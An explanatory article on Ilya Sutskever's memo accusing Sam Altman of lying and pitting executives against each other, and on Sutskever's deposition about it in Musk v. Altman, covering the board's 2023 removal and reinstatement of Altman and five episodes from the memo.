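# Ilya Sutskever's memo and deposition on Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI

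## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and why was Sutskever questioned about it?

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and was its chief scientist until 2024. In autumn 2023 he was also on its board of directors, and he sent three fellow directors a 52-page memo accusing the chief executive, Sam Altman, of lying and of setting executives against one another. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and within five days agreed to take him back. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, later sued the company over its shift to operating for profit. Lawyers in that case questioned Sutskever under oath about the memo on 1 October 2025.

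### The people and the board

Altman, Musk, Sutskever and the engineer Greg Brockman founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over Musk's case, recounts what came next in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), published by FindLaw. The founders came to think that donations would never cover the cost of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people in all areas. In March 2019, a year after Musk had left the board, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary whose investors could earn capped returns. The nonprofit then moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the subsidiary. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in 2019, another $2 billion in 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023.

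The nonprofit's board remained the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" (OpenAI, 2023), and Microsoft, despite its investment, had no seat on it. In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever, and Brockman, who was the company's president and chaired the board. The other three were independent directors who held no shares: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

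The board had six directors, so removing Altman required four votes. The three independent directors needed one more, and nobody could expect it to come from Altman or Brockman, so they needed Sutskever's.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, led research, product and safety at OpenAI. She was not on the board, but Sutskever got most of the memo's screenshots from her, and she became interim chief executive when the board removed Altman.

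### The removal and the return

The whole reversal took less than a week.

- **Friday 17 November.** The board announced that Altman would leave both his job and his seat. After "a deliberative review process", it wrote, it had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board in doing its work. It gave no example. Murati took over as interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chair and his place on the board, though the directors expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned hours later, and Fortune (2023) took the move as a show of solidarity with Altman.
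- **Saturday 18 and Sunday 19 November.** Talks about bringing Altman back went on through the weekend. Sutskever later testified that the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival company that former OpenAI employees had founded, and that this idea died very quickly. Overnight into Monday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Toner told the staff in a Slack message, which appears in a catalogue of the trial exhibits on Hugging Face.
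- **Monday 20 November.** Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman. OpenAI had gone through two interim chiefs in three days, and Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, was unsure whether Shear's appointment was temporary too. OpenAI's employees wrote to the board demanding that every director resign and that Altman and Brockman return. Otherwise, they warned, they might follow the two men to Microsoft.
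- **Tuesday 21 November, late in the evening in San Francisco (already Wednesday 22 November further east).** OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to come back as chief executive under a restructured board, as reported in Courthouse News' *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI as CEO*.

Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* reports that Altman's side first asked for all the directors to leave. By holding out, the directors kept D'Angelo on the board, won the departing members a say in who would replace them, and secured an independent investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. Sutskever had by then come to support Altman's return.

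Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. When asked why at his deposition, he said he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He announced that company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024.

Outsiders still did not know what Altman had allegedly been less than candid about. Musk insisted that "the public should be informed" of the reason for the firing, according to the headline of Mollman (2023), *Sam Altman has been reinstated as OpenAI CEO*. Musk's lawsuit eventually made part of the answer public.

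### Musk v. Altman

Musk first sued in San Francisco in February 2024 and filed the federal case, Musk v. Altman, that August. He had given OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He alleged that Altman and Brockman, with Microsoft's help, had turned the charity he funded into a business and enriched themselves.

Fortune (2025) reported that the judge saw the whole case as depending on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. A gift toward a charity's general purposes creates no trust, but a gift for a specific purpose can, and the donor may then be able to sue if the charity uses the money for something else. Musk maintained that he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and keep its technology open source. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had attached no conditions. Musk also alleged fraud, arguing that in late 2017 and early 2018 Altman and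 Brockman had assured him of their commitment to the nonprofit while privately planning something else. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims.

Altman's removal in November 2023 entered the case in two ways, though it seems at first to have little to do with the dispute. The promises at issue dated from 2015 to 2018, and Musk made his last payment in September 2020.

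One issue in Musk's lawsuit was control of the nonprofit. His first complaint, as Fortune (2024) reported it, alleged that Altman, Brockman and Microsoft had worked together to push out the majority of the board, who were responsible for holding OpenAI to its original mission. A passage of the complaint reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, shows that the board's make-up mattered to Musk because, under OpenAI's licence to Microsoft, the nonprofit's board was to decide whether OpenAI had attained AGI. Musk's lawyers claimed that Altman had hand-picked the new directors and that Microsoft had approved them. If so, the directors making that decision owed their seats to Altman and Microsoft, the two parties with the most at stake in it.

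The removal also mattered to the case because it bore on Altman's honesty. The fraud claim depended on whether Altman had meant what he told Musk, and the board had dismissed him for a lack of candour. Musk's side relied heavily on this at the trial. In closing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told jurors: "If you cannot trust him, if you don't believe him, they cannot win." This is an indirect argument based on character, since the board's loss of confidence in Altman in 2023 does not show that he deceived Musk in 2017.

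In July 2025 Thomas Hixson, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes before the trial, ordered OpenAI to give Musk its documents on the firing. He agreed that they were "relevant" to the charitable trust and fraud claims, according to *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025). The order also granted Musk's request for material on alleged conflicts of interest involving Altman and Brockman, according to *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (MLex, 2025).

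This is almost certainly the ruling that came up at Sutskever's deposition three months later. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, relied on it, although Musk had won the ruling against OpenAI. She had been asking how often Toner and McCauley came to board meetings in person and where they lived, and Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, asked what that had to do with the lawsuit. Eddy answered that the magistrate had held the events of November 2023 to be relevant. Agnolucci read the ruling more narrowly, as covering the termination and not the board's process, but Sutskever went on answering.

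Gonzalez Rogers kept some evidence about the removal from the jury, even though the subject had been relevant before trial. Her *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred defence witnesses from testifying that a prominent law firm had independently investigated the dismissal. It also excluded a Wall Street Journal article about the removal because nobody who wrote it would be at the trial to answer questions.

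### The deposition

A deposition is the questioning of a witness under oath before trial, usually in a conference room with no judge present. A court reporter records every word. Lawyers for each side ask questions, and the witness's own lawyer can object, but the witness usually answers anyway and a judge can rule on the objection later. The exception is when the lawyer instructs the witness not to answer, normally to protect confidential legal advice. Agnolucci went beyond that normal use when she also told Sutskever not to state the value of his OpenAI shares.

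Sutskever was a witness in the case, not a defendant. He gave his deposition on video in San Francisco, with a seven-hour limit, and the session was still going after eight in the evening. Molo, of MoloLamken, questioned him for Musk, and Eddy, of Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, questioned him for OpenAI. Russell Cohen of Dechert appeared for Microsoft, and Agnolucci, of Cooley, represented Sutskever. The session was bad-tempered, and at one point the court reporter refused to continue until the lawyers stopped talking over each other.

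Who asked the questions affects how to read Sutskever's answers. Molo wanted Sutskever himself to put the memo's accusations on the record, so he asked him whether they had been his view at the time. Eddy wanted to show how little support the accusations had, so she went through the memo page by page, asking whom Sutskever had spoken to. Sutskever answered both lawyers under oath, but each chose questions to suit a client, and neither was trying to get a complete account from him.

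The public has only part of what he said. At the start of the day Agnolucci had designated the transcript "highly confidential", for lawyers' eyes only. The excerpts that came out first are available as plain text in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which a reader typed up and posted to an online forum. In a few places the lines of that copy are out of order, so that an answer turns up ahead of its question. It covers these pages:

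| Transcript pages | Questioner | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 128–132 | Molo | How Sutskever prepared the memo and sent it |
| 166–169 | Molo | The Saturday after the removal; the board's decision to resign |
| 300–312 | Eddy | The board's process, the memo's sources, Anthropic, how long Sutskever had considered a removal |
| 349–353 | Molo | Sutskever's departure, financial interest and legal fees; disputes between the lawyers |

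The excerpts contain 27 numbered pages out of at least 353, or about one in thirteen. Molo asks why the board decided to resign and reinstate Altman, but the excerpt ends before Sutskever replies. Eddy refers more than once to pages of the memo that Sutskever had already gone over with Molo, but the excerpts include hardly any of that discussion.

Molo ended the day by declaring that the deposition was not finished, but Agnolucci refused to bring Sutskever back. Hixson sided with Musk and ordered a second deposition about Sutskever's stake in OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025). He also ordered Sutskever to hand over that memo, a separate one in which Sutskever criticised Brockman. Sutskever objected that the inquiry into his finances invaded his privacy. According to CTech, Hixson declined to begin contempt proceedings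 against him but told him to complete the deposition.

More of the evidence became public in January 2026, when the court unsealed thousands of pages. They included partial depositions of Sutskever, Altman, Brockman, Murati, Toner and McCauley, according to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026). The release added some details that were not in the first excerpts. For instance, Heath mentions that Sutskever held $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares at the time of the removal, the kind of figure Agnolucci had told him not to give. It is unclear how many more pages of the 1 October transcript were released.

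The trial opened on 27 April 2026 and added documents to the record, such as the employees' letter and the text messages between Murati and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, during the crisis. Sutskever testified in person on 11 May. It is uncertain whether the trial made any more of his deposition public, and no complete transcript appears to have been released.

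## How was the memo written, sent and made public?

Sutskever told the independent directors what he thought of Altman before he wrote any of it down. He said at his deposition that he had discussed Altman with D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, and that they were concerned by what he told them. Nobody asked him for evidence until after some of these talks.

### The request for screenshots

Sutskever was not sure who had asked. When Molo pressed him, he first said it was "most likely Adam D'Angelo", and then that it was either D'Angelo or all three directors together. He could not recall when he was asked. As best he could recall the wording, D'Angelo asked whether he had screenshots.

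Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026), a report on Sutskever's trial testimony, attributes the request to OpenAI's board. "Board" here must mean the three independent directors, since Sutskever was keeping the discussions from Altman.

The directors had therefore already heard the accusations when they received the memo, and they wanted something to back them up. Sutskever had also decided by then that Altman should be fired. When Molo asked whether he had wanted the directors to act on what he wrote, he replied that he wanted them to be aware of it, but that in his opinion action was appropriate. He specified "termination" when Molo asked what action he meant.

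It is less clear how long Sutskever spent collecting the evidence. According to Reuters, he told the jury that he had gathered evidence for the board for about a year. At the deposition, he said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and that he collected the screenshots because the directors asked for them. The accounts could both be true if he was keeping material before anyone asked for it, but he does not mention doing so in the released excerpts. The deposition is the better source on this point because Molo questioned him step by step about how he prepared the memo.

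Most of the screenshots, perhaps all, came from Murati. Sutskever thought it "possible and likely" that he had shown her the finished document, though he had no definite memory of doing so. He showed it to nobody else at OpenAI before it went to the directors.

### What the memo looks like

Sutskever testified that he had been "pretty careful" about what he put in the memo. He wanted to build up a picture from "a large number of small pieces of evidence", which explains the memo's length and layout. On the first page he concludes that Altman shows "a consistent pattern of lying", undermines his executives and pits them against one another. The titled sections that follow each cover a kind of behaviour or a particular episode, using screenshots and Sutskever's short explanations.

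The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows part of the order of the memo's contents, because Eddy directed Sutskever around the document using the running numbers that lawyers stamp on every page they exchange in a lawsuit. She called page 529 the second page, so the memo starts at 528. The middle column below is based on that starting page.

| Stamped page | Page of the memo | What is there |
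|---|---|---|
| 528 | 1 | The opening charge against Altman |
| 529 | 2 | Altman's departure from the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and a remark about Brockman's departure from the payments company Stripe |
| 531 | 4 | Part of the section "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" |
| 540–541 | 13–14 | The section "Pitting People Against Each Other", with examples under headings such as "Daniela versus Mira" |
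| 542 | 15 | A reference to Peter Welinder as a witness |
| 548 | 21 | The start of an episode involving the researcher Jakub Pachocki |
| 564 | 37 | The section "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback" |
| 565–566 | 38–39 | A screenshot of Murati's review of Altman |
| 570 | 43 | A screenshot of text messages between Brockman and Altman |

In these titles "Mira" is Murati, "Jason" is the OpenAI lawyer Jason Kwon, and "Daniela" is Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. The DSB is the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new OpenAI models for safety before release.

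The numbering is also consistent with the memo's reported length. Molo mentioned "your 52-page memo" in a question, and Sutskever answered "Correct". A 52-page document starting at 528 would end at 579, and every page Eddy mentioned falls within that range. The excerpts contain nothing about the last nine pages.

The memo also suggested people the directors could talk to. Eddy named two of them, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, who both worked on research at OpenAI. The suggestions gave the directors a way to test what Sutskever had written, so the memo may not have been written purely to get Altman dismissed. Sutskever did not know whether the directors had followed up on the suggestions, and he had not discussed it with them.

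The excerpts contain very little of the memo's wording. The lawyers read out some headings and five passages, none longer than a couple of sentences. The court reporter marked these passages "As Read", meaning that she took down what the lawyer said aloud, not what was on the page. At least one is garbled. In a sentence about Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother and now Anthropic's chief executive, the words about having Brockman fired appear twice. The transcript is good evidence of what the memo alleges, but not a reliable source for its exact wording.

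### How Sutskever sent it

Molo asked Sutskever why he had not sent the memo to the whole board, and Sutskever said he was having the discussions only with the independent directors. He said he had left out Altman because, if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

This was a prediction, and in the excerpts Sutskever gave no example of Altman ending such a discussion before. The secrecy also meant that neither Altman nor anyone else who might have disputed the memo's account of events had a chance to answer it before the directors relied on it.

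Sutskever used what Molo called "a form of a disappearing email" because he worried that the memos would leak. When Molo asked what he feared would happen if they did, he would only call it "a generalized concern". Futurism's *Trial by Fire* describes large PDF files sent with Gmail's self-destructing email function, which lets the sender set a date after which the recipient can no longer open the message. *Trial by Fire* retells part of *The Optimist*, a 2025 book about Altman by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

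Futurism's retelling names both Sutskever and Murati as senders of the files, but Sutskever testified that he sent the memo and was not certain Murati had seen the final version. Murati may have sent the directors material of her own, or the retelling may have combined her role in supplying the screenshots with his in sending the document. His sworn testimony about the memo is better evidence than a summary of a book.

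Although the email was designed to expire, the memo survived, and the lawyers' copy probably came from Sutskever's own files. Toner's Slack message about Shear's appointment is stamped with page numbers 525 and 526 and a label that begins with Sutskever's name. The memo starts at 528, so it very likely belongs to the same batch of documents, which Sutskever handed over for the lawsuit.

### The Brockman memo

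Sutskever also wrote a memo criticising Brockman. He agreed with Molo that it was "similar" to the one about Altman and that he had sent it "to the board", which again must mean the independent directors, since Brockman chaired the board. He spoke of "those memos" when he explained the disappearing email, so he probably sent both the same way.

Nobody has published the Brockman memo, so its specific accusations are unknown. One possible subject is a claim on the second page of the Altman memo that Stripe had in effect fired Brockman. Another is Murati's complaint, which Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal, that Brockman went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed, even though he reported to her. Sutskever was relying heavily on Murati at the time and may well have used her complaint, but no public evidence shows that the Brockman memo includes either accusation.

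Sutskever said at the deposition that his lawyers had a copy. Molo complained that they had not handed it over, and Agnolucci replied that Musk's side had never asked for it.

### How the public learned of the memos

The directors did not publish or describe the memo when they dismissed Altman, perhaps partly because of Murati. According to *OpenAI #12*, thezvi's detailed blog summary of Hagey's reporting, they felt unable to reveal that so much of their information came from her. Publishing the memo would almost certainly have exposed her, since her screenshots appeared throughout it.

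Hagey's article, *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, appeared on 28 March 2025, sixteen months after the removal. According to thezvi's summary, Sutskever had collected dozens of examples of alleged lies and other toxic behaviour by Altman, largely backed by screenshots from Murati's Slack channel. One example in the article was what Altman had told Murati about a lawyer's view of a safety review. The memo has a section on the same dispute, so whoever spoke to Hagey evidently knew at least some of the memo's contents. Sutskever testified that he had not talked to her and did not know who had.

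A second reporter, Karen Hao, published *Empire of AI* in 2025 and wrote about the same events in the Atlantic. Fortune (2025), drawing on her article, reported that several executives, including Murati and Sutskever, had questioned whether Altman was suited to the job. By the summer of 2025, journalists relying mostly on anonymous sources had reported that Sutskever had assembled a file on Altman and had described roughly what was in it.

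Excerpts from the transcript of Sutskever's deposition were public by early November 2025. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* described the deposition as newly unsealed and the first time he had spoken publicly about the events. For two years, people in the technology industry had been asking "What did Ilya see?", a running joke about what might have turned him against Altman. The Verge's report on the transcript opened with that question, as quoted in Slashdot's 6 November post *Why Sam Altman Was Booted From OpenAI, According To New Testimony*.

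In April 2026, the New Yorker published the fullest account of the memos, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had read them. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed the 16,000-word article the following week in the podcast episode *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*.

The article also drew on a larger set of papers by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he left for Anthropic. He kept more than 200 pages of notes from his time at OpenAI, according to Tech Brew. Nothing suggests that Sutskever included these notes in what he sent to the directors.

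In one of the article's best-known lines, Farrow and Marantz wrote of "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) applies that phrase to the papers of Sutskever and Amodei together, not to the 52-page memo alone. By writing "alleged", the reporters described what the documents contained without vouching for every item.

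### Fifty-two pages or seventy?

The New Yorker article put Sutskever's material on Altman and Brockman at roughly 70 pages. The figure of 52 pages that Molo gave at the deposition covers only Exhibit 19, the memo about Altman.

If both counts are accurate and the remaining pages are all from the Brockman memo, that memo is about 18 pages long. This is only an estimate, because the New Yorker's figure is rounded and its reporters may have worked from copies laid out differently from the lawyers'. The higher count is no reason to think that the memo about Altman grew after Sutskever sent it, or that Musk's lawyers had an incomplete version.

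### Is the memo itself public?

"Exhibit 19" is the memo's deposition number. Lawyers number the documents they show a witness so that the transcript makes clear which one they are discussing. Numbering a document doesn't make it public or put it before a jury. To use it at trial, a party has to offer it again and the judge has to admit it. For example, Molo showed Sutskever Hagey's Wall Street Journal article as Exhibit 20, but it is very probably the Journal article that the judge kept from the jury.

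It is unclear whether the memo was admitted as evidence at the trial. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the trial exhibits released up to 1 May and does not include the memo. But Sutskever did not testify until 11 May, and his testimony was the most natural time for Musk's lawyers to offer it. Reuters' report from that day covers his testimony about the memo but does not mention an exhibit, and it cites the deposition for the memo's length. This is weak evidence that the jury never saw the memo, since a short news story can easily leave out an exhibit number.

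No complete copy of the memo appears to be public. Readers have the opening charge, some section headings, the few passages that lawyers read aloud, and what journalists have reported. Without the full text and all the screenshots, they cannot check whether a message quoted in the memo reads differently in its original conversation. The Brockman memo is also unpublished, because Hixson's order required Sutskever only to give it to Musk's lawyers.

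## What does the memo accuse Altman of?

Sutskever opens the memo by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern" of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He agreed under oath that this had been his view. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reports that he repeated the charge at the trial in May 2026 and called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI".

That remark helps explain why a chief scientist would fill 52 pages mostly with office disputes about who runs research, who sits in on a meeting and what a lawyer said. Sutskever seems to have thought that a company led this way could not be trusted to build AGI safely, even if no single episode was a disaster.

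Five episodes are public in some detail, mainly because Eddy asked Sutskever about them. As OpenAI's lawyer, she had good reason to pick the ones with the thinnest support, so they may not be the strongest in the memo. But at least one, about safety review, is probably among the stronger ones, since Molo had already questioned Sutskever about part of that section, which suggests that Musk's side thought it useful too.

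### False statements, incompatible statements and undecided conflicts

Sutskever used the word "lying" for more than one kind of conduct, and each kind takes different evidence to prove.

The simplest accusation is that Altman told someone something false. Showing this requires evidence of what he said and what the facts were, and showing that he lied also requires evidence that he didn't believe what he said.

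Incompatible statements are harder to judge. If Altman told two people opposite things about a fact, at least one of the statements was false, and the two could discover this by comparing what he told them. If the statements were about plans, he may not have lied to either person. He may have changed his mind between the conversations, or spoken so vaguely that each person heard what they hoped to hear.

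When two people want things that can't both happen, a chief executive can refuse to choose between them without saying anything false. They may well end up fighting and blaming him, but he has deceived them only if he led each of them to expect to win.

| Episode | What Sutskever alleged | Kind of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo and the DSB | Altman misreported a lawyer's opinion to Murati | False statement |
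| "Daniela versus Mira" | Altman pitted Daniela Amodei against Murati | Unclear, because the details are not public |
| Dario Amodei's conditions | Altman would neither accept nor reject them | Undecided conflict |
| Jakub Pachocki | Altman told Pachocki and Sutskever conflicting things | Incompatible statements |
| "Subtle retaliation" | Altman punished Murati for criticising him | None of the three; the complaint is about his treatment of a critic |

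Only one of the five is plainly an accusation that Altman said something factually false, and it also has the best evidence.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board

The DSB reviewed new models before release and seems to have been a joint body with Microsoft. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, refers to a joint safety committee of the two companies that ruled on individual features as well as whole models. In winter 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. According to the New Yorker article, the unapproved features included one that let users "fine-tune" the model, or adapt it to particular tasks, and another that deployed it as a personal assistant.

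The directors had already found Altman wrong about a safety approval when Sutskever sent them a similar story about GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023. People could honestly disagree about whether a variant of an already reviewed model needed its own review, so a lawyer's opinion would have mattered.

According to Farrow and Marantz's description of the memo, Altman told Murati that GPT-4 Turbo did not need safety approval, citing Kwon. When Murati asked Kwon about it on Slack, Kwon replied, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression".

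Murati later gave her own account under oath, in a recorded deposition that jurors watched on 6 May 2026. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports her testimony that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not have to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said "No". She said she had checked with Kwon and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing". Peters does not name the model, but the claim Murati attributes to Altman and her check with Kwon both match the episode in the memo.

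Murati's testimony makes this accusation much stronger. She heard Altman's statement herself, and she heard Kwon contradict it. Kwon's Slack message also supports her, and he wrote it at the time, so it does not depend on anyone's later memory. It is hard to doubt that Altman gave her a wrong account of Kwon's position.

It is less certain that Altman lied, because Murati could not say what he and Kwon had told each other. Kwon may, for example, have told Altman that a variant might not need a full review, and Altman may have reported that it definitely did not. Kwon's word "impression" would suit a misunderstanding like that, but an employee might also choose it to be polite when writing about his chief executive. Murati called the difference between the two men's accounts "misalignment", a milder term than the one Sutskever used in his section title.

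The direction of the errors counts against Altman. He was wrong about both GPT-4's features and GPT-4 Turbo in a way that made a release easier. Someone who was merely careless about safety approvals should sometimes think a review was unfinished when it was done. But two cases are very few, and nobody collecting complaints about Altman would have recorded a mistake in the other direction.

Sutskever knew much less about the episode than Murati did. All the screenshots in the section came from her. Eddy's questions suggest that the memo also describes Kwon as disturbed by his discussions with Altman. When Eddy asked whether that was true, Sutskever said he got the information from Murati and believed it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. When Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there, Sutskever said he had thought he knew at the time but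 realised in hindsight that he did not.

These answers damage the memo less than they may seem to. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, and he said no. The accusation that Altman misreported Kwon's opinion also doesn't depend on whether the review later took place. Peters reports Murati's testimony that she made sure the model went through the board, to be safe, which suggests that the review did take place.

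Her precaution limits what the episode shows about safety. If the model was GPT-4 Turbo, as it appears to have been, what Altman told her did not lead to its release without a review. But the episode does show that the company's safeguard depended on an executive who was willing to check what her boss told her.

Kwon, who still works at OpenAI, does not appear to have given his own account in public. An OpenAI representative told the New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal". That leaves open whether Altman's statement was true.

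### "Daniela versus Mira"

The memo's section on pitting people against each other gives Daniela Amodei and Murati as an example. Eddy asked Sutskever only who had told him about it, and Sutskever said Murati had. The public record does not show what Altman said to either woman or what they were competing over.

The episode must have been at least roughly three years old when Sutskever wrote the memo, because Amodei left OpenAI in 2020. Its age gives some support to the word "consistent" in Sutskever's opening charge, since it means he was describing conduct that extended beyond one short period. But he was also relying on Murati's memory of an old quarrel with Amodei, who by then helped run a competitor.

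A better-documented confrontation from the same period may or may not be connected. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi quotes the New Yorker's account, which is based on Dario Amodei's notes and a person briefed on the exchange. Altman called in Dario and Daniela and told them he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied saying anything like that. Altman then denied making the claim, and Daniela replied, "You just said that." Altman told the reporters this was not quite how he remembered it and said he had accused the two only of "political behavior".

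The account does not name the executive, and Sutskever was not asked about the confrontation in the released excerpts. The executive may have been Murati, which would explain the heading in the memo. If the confrontation happened as the notes describe, Altman attributed an accusation to a colleague who had not made it, then denied his own words minutes later. That would be worse than anything known about "Daniela versus Mira". It would also resemble the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, in which Murati asked the person Altman had cited and got a different answer.

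At the trial, Murati supported the general charge. Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that she answered "yes" when lawyers asked whether Altman had pitted executives against one another. Murati was Sutskever's source for the Amodei example, so her answer shows that she stands by what she told him, but it is not a second, independent account.

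### Dario Amodei's conditions

A later example in the memo is headed "Dario versus Greg, Ilya". Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman fired. Sutskever complained that Altman took no firm position on these demands.

Eddy asked why Sutskever was blaming Altman for something Amodei had tried to do. Sutskever said that, as he recalled the passage, he was faulting Altman "for not accepting or rejecting Dario's conditions". He said he did not know the conditions precisely, but thought overall that they were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright.

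This answer describes Altman neither accepting nor refusing Amodei's demands, which does not amount to deceit. Altman had practical reasons to put off a decision. If he refused, he might lose Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety work and had helped pitch Microsoft's investment. If he agreed, he would have to dismiss one co-founder and put Amodei in charge of research above another, Sutskever. Amodei left anyway in 2020 and took colleagues with him.

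Sutskever was also a party to this dispute, as the heading, which names him, shows. He wanted Altman to take his side, and Altman would not. The memo reads more like a grievance here than in the other four episodes.

A further claim in the New Yorker article would make the episode more serious. The article reports Altman assured some researchers that Brockman would have less authority as a manager, and also made a deal with Brockman and Sutskever without telling the researchers. Under the deal, which thezvi quotes, Altman would get the title of chief executive and would resign if the other two ever judged it necessary. All three men confirmed the pact, though Brockman called it informal and Altman disputed the reporters' description.

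If both reports are right, Altman was giving the two camps incompatible ideas of how much power Brockman would have. The pact would also have given Altman a personal reason to avoid a decision, because Amodei was asking him to fire Brockman, one of the two men who could together ask him to step down. But Sutskever makes neither point in the passage Eddy read out, and he could hardly have complained about a secret deal he had joined.

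After those same years, Amodei was at least as dissatisfied as Sutskever. In his notes, which the New Yorker quotes, he wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." The two men had wanted opposite outcomes, so Altman favouring one side can't explain both complaints. Their complaints are consistent with Altman letting each side keep hoping it would get what it wanted.

### What Altman told Sutskever and Pachocki

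The episode involving Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, may be the longest in the memo. Judging by the stamped page numbers, it could fill up to sixteen pages, unless other sections come in between. Sutskever introduced it as an example of nearly everything he accused Altman of: lying, undermining Murati and Sutskever, and pitting Pachocki against Sutskever.

Press reports from late 2023, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, say that Altman promoted Pachocki to director of research early that autumn. They say this upset Sutskever, the chief scientist, who told fellow directors it was part of a long-running pattern in which Altman set employees against each other or promised two executives the same responsibilities. The New Yorker's summary of the papers it obtained includes a complaint that Altman offered the same job to two people. This may refer to the same episode, but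 the summary covers Amodei's papers as well as Sutskever's.

Eddy asked what the lying consisted of. Sutskever answered that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run".

Eddy then asked whether Sutskever had perceived that as lying. It was probably her most important question about the memo's wording, but he never answered it. Agnolucci objected, said the questioning was "bordering on harassing the witness" and threatened to shut it down. The lawyers argued over whether the details of the episodes were relevant, then Eddy moved on to another page.

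Sutskever's phrase "would be run" suggests that Altman had been talking about the future. If Altman promised both men the leadership of research while intending to give it to only one, he deceived the other. If he sincerely promised it to Sutskever in the spring and came to prefer Pachocki by September, he broke a promise but did not lie. He may also have given each of them warm but vague assurances about how important they would be. The public evidence doesn't include what he said to either man or when he said it, so it is unclear which of these happened.

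Sutskever witnessed half of this episode directly, because he knew what Altman had told him. He must have learned what Altman told Pachocki from Pachocki or someone else, but he did not explain at the deposition how he found out. He was not a direct witness to the GPT-4 Turbo episode or the quarrel between Murati and Daniela Amodei. He also had more at stake here than in the other episodes, because the promotion affected his own position at OpenAI.

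Murati's testimony makes Sutskever's account more believable. She testified that she had worried about Altman telling one person one thing and someone else "completely the opposite", according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Sutskever made the same complaint about Altman's conduct involving Pachocki, but Murati was not competing for control of research. However, she was speaking generally, and the coverage does not connect her remark to Pachocki.

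The memo also describes the episode as undermining Murati, who oversaw research as chief technology officer. None of the public testimony explains how. The passage Eddy read out then mentions joint work with Brockman and Pachocki, in words that the court reporter may have garbled. Altman may have made arrangements with those two that bypassed Murati. She did complain about Brockman bypassing her, but no public source ties the complaint to Pachocki's promotion.

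### Murati's feedback and what followed

Sutskever called the last of the five episodes "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". The section includes a screenshot of Murati's review of Altman and discusses Diane Yoon's presence at meetings between the two.

Murati's criticisms are easier to establish than Altman's response to them. The trial exhibits include a document dated 30 September 2022 listing her complaints, which she apparently shared with him. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes from it at length. Murati wrote that constant panic about projects, people and goals was producing "chaos and churn", and that OpenAI talked about focus while trying to do everything quickly. She also wrote that the company's top goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman held that it did not matter how they got there.

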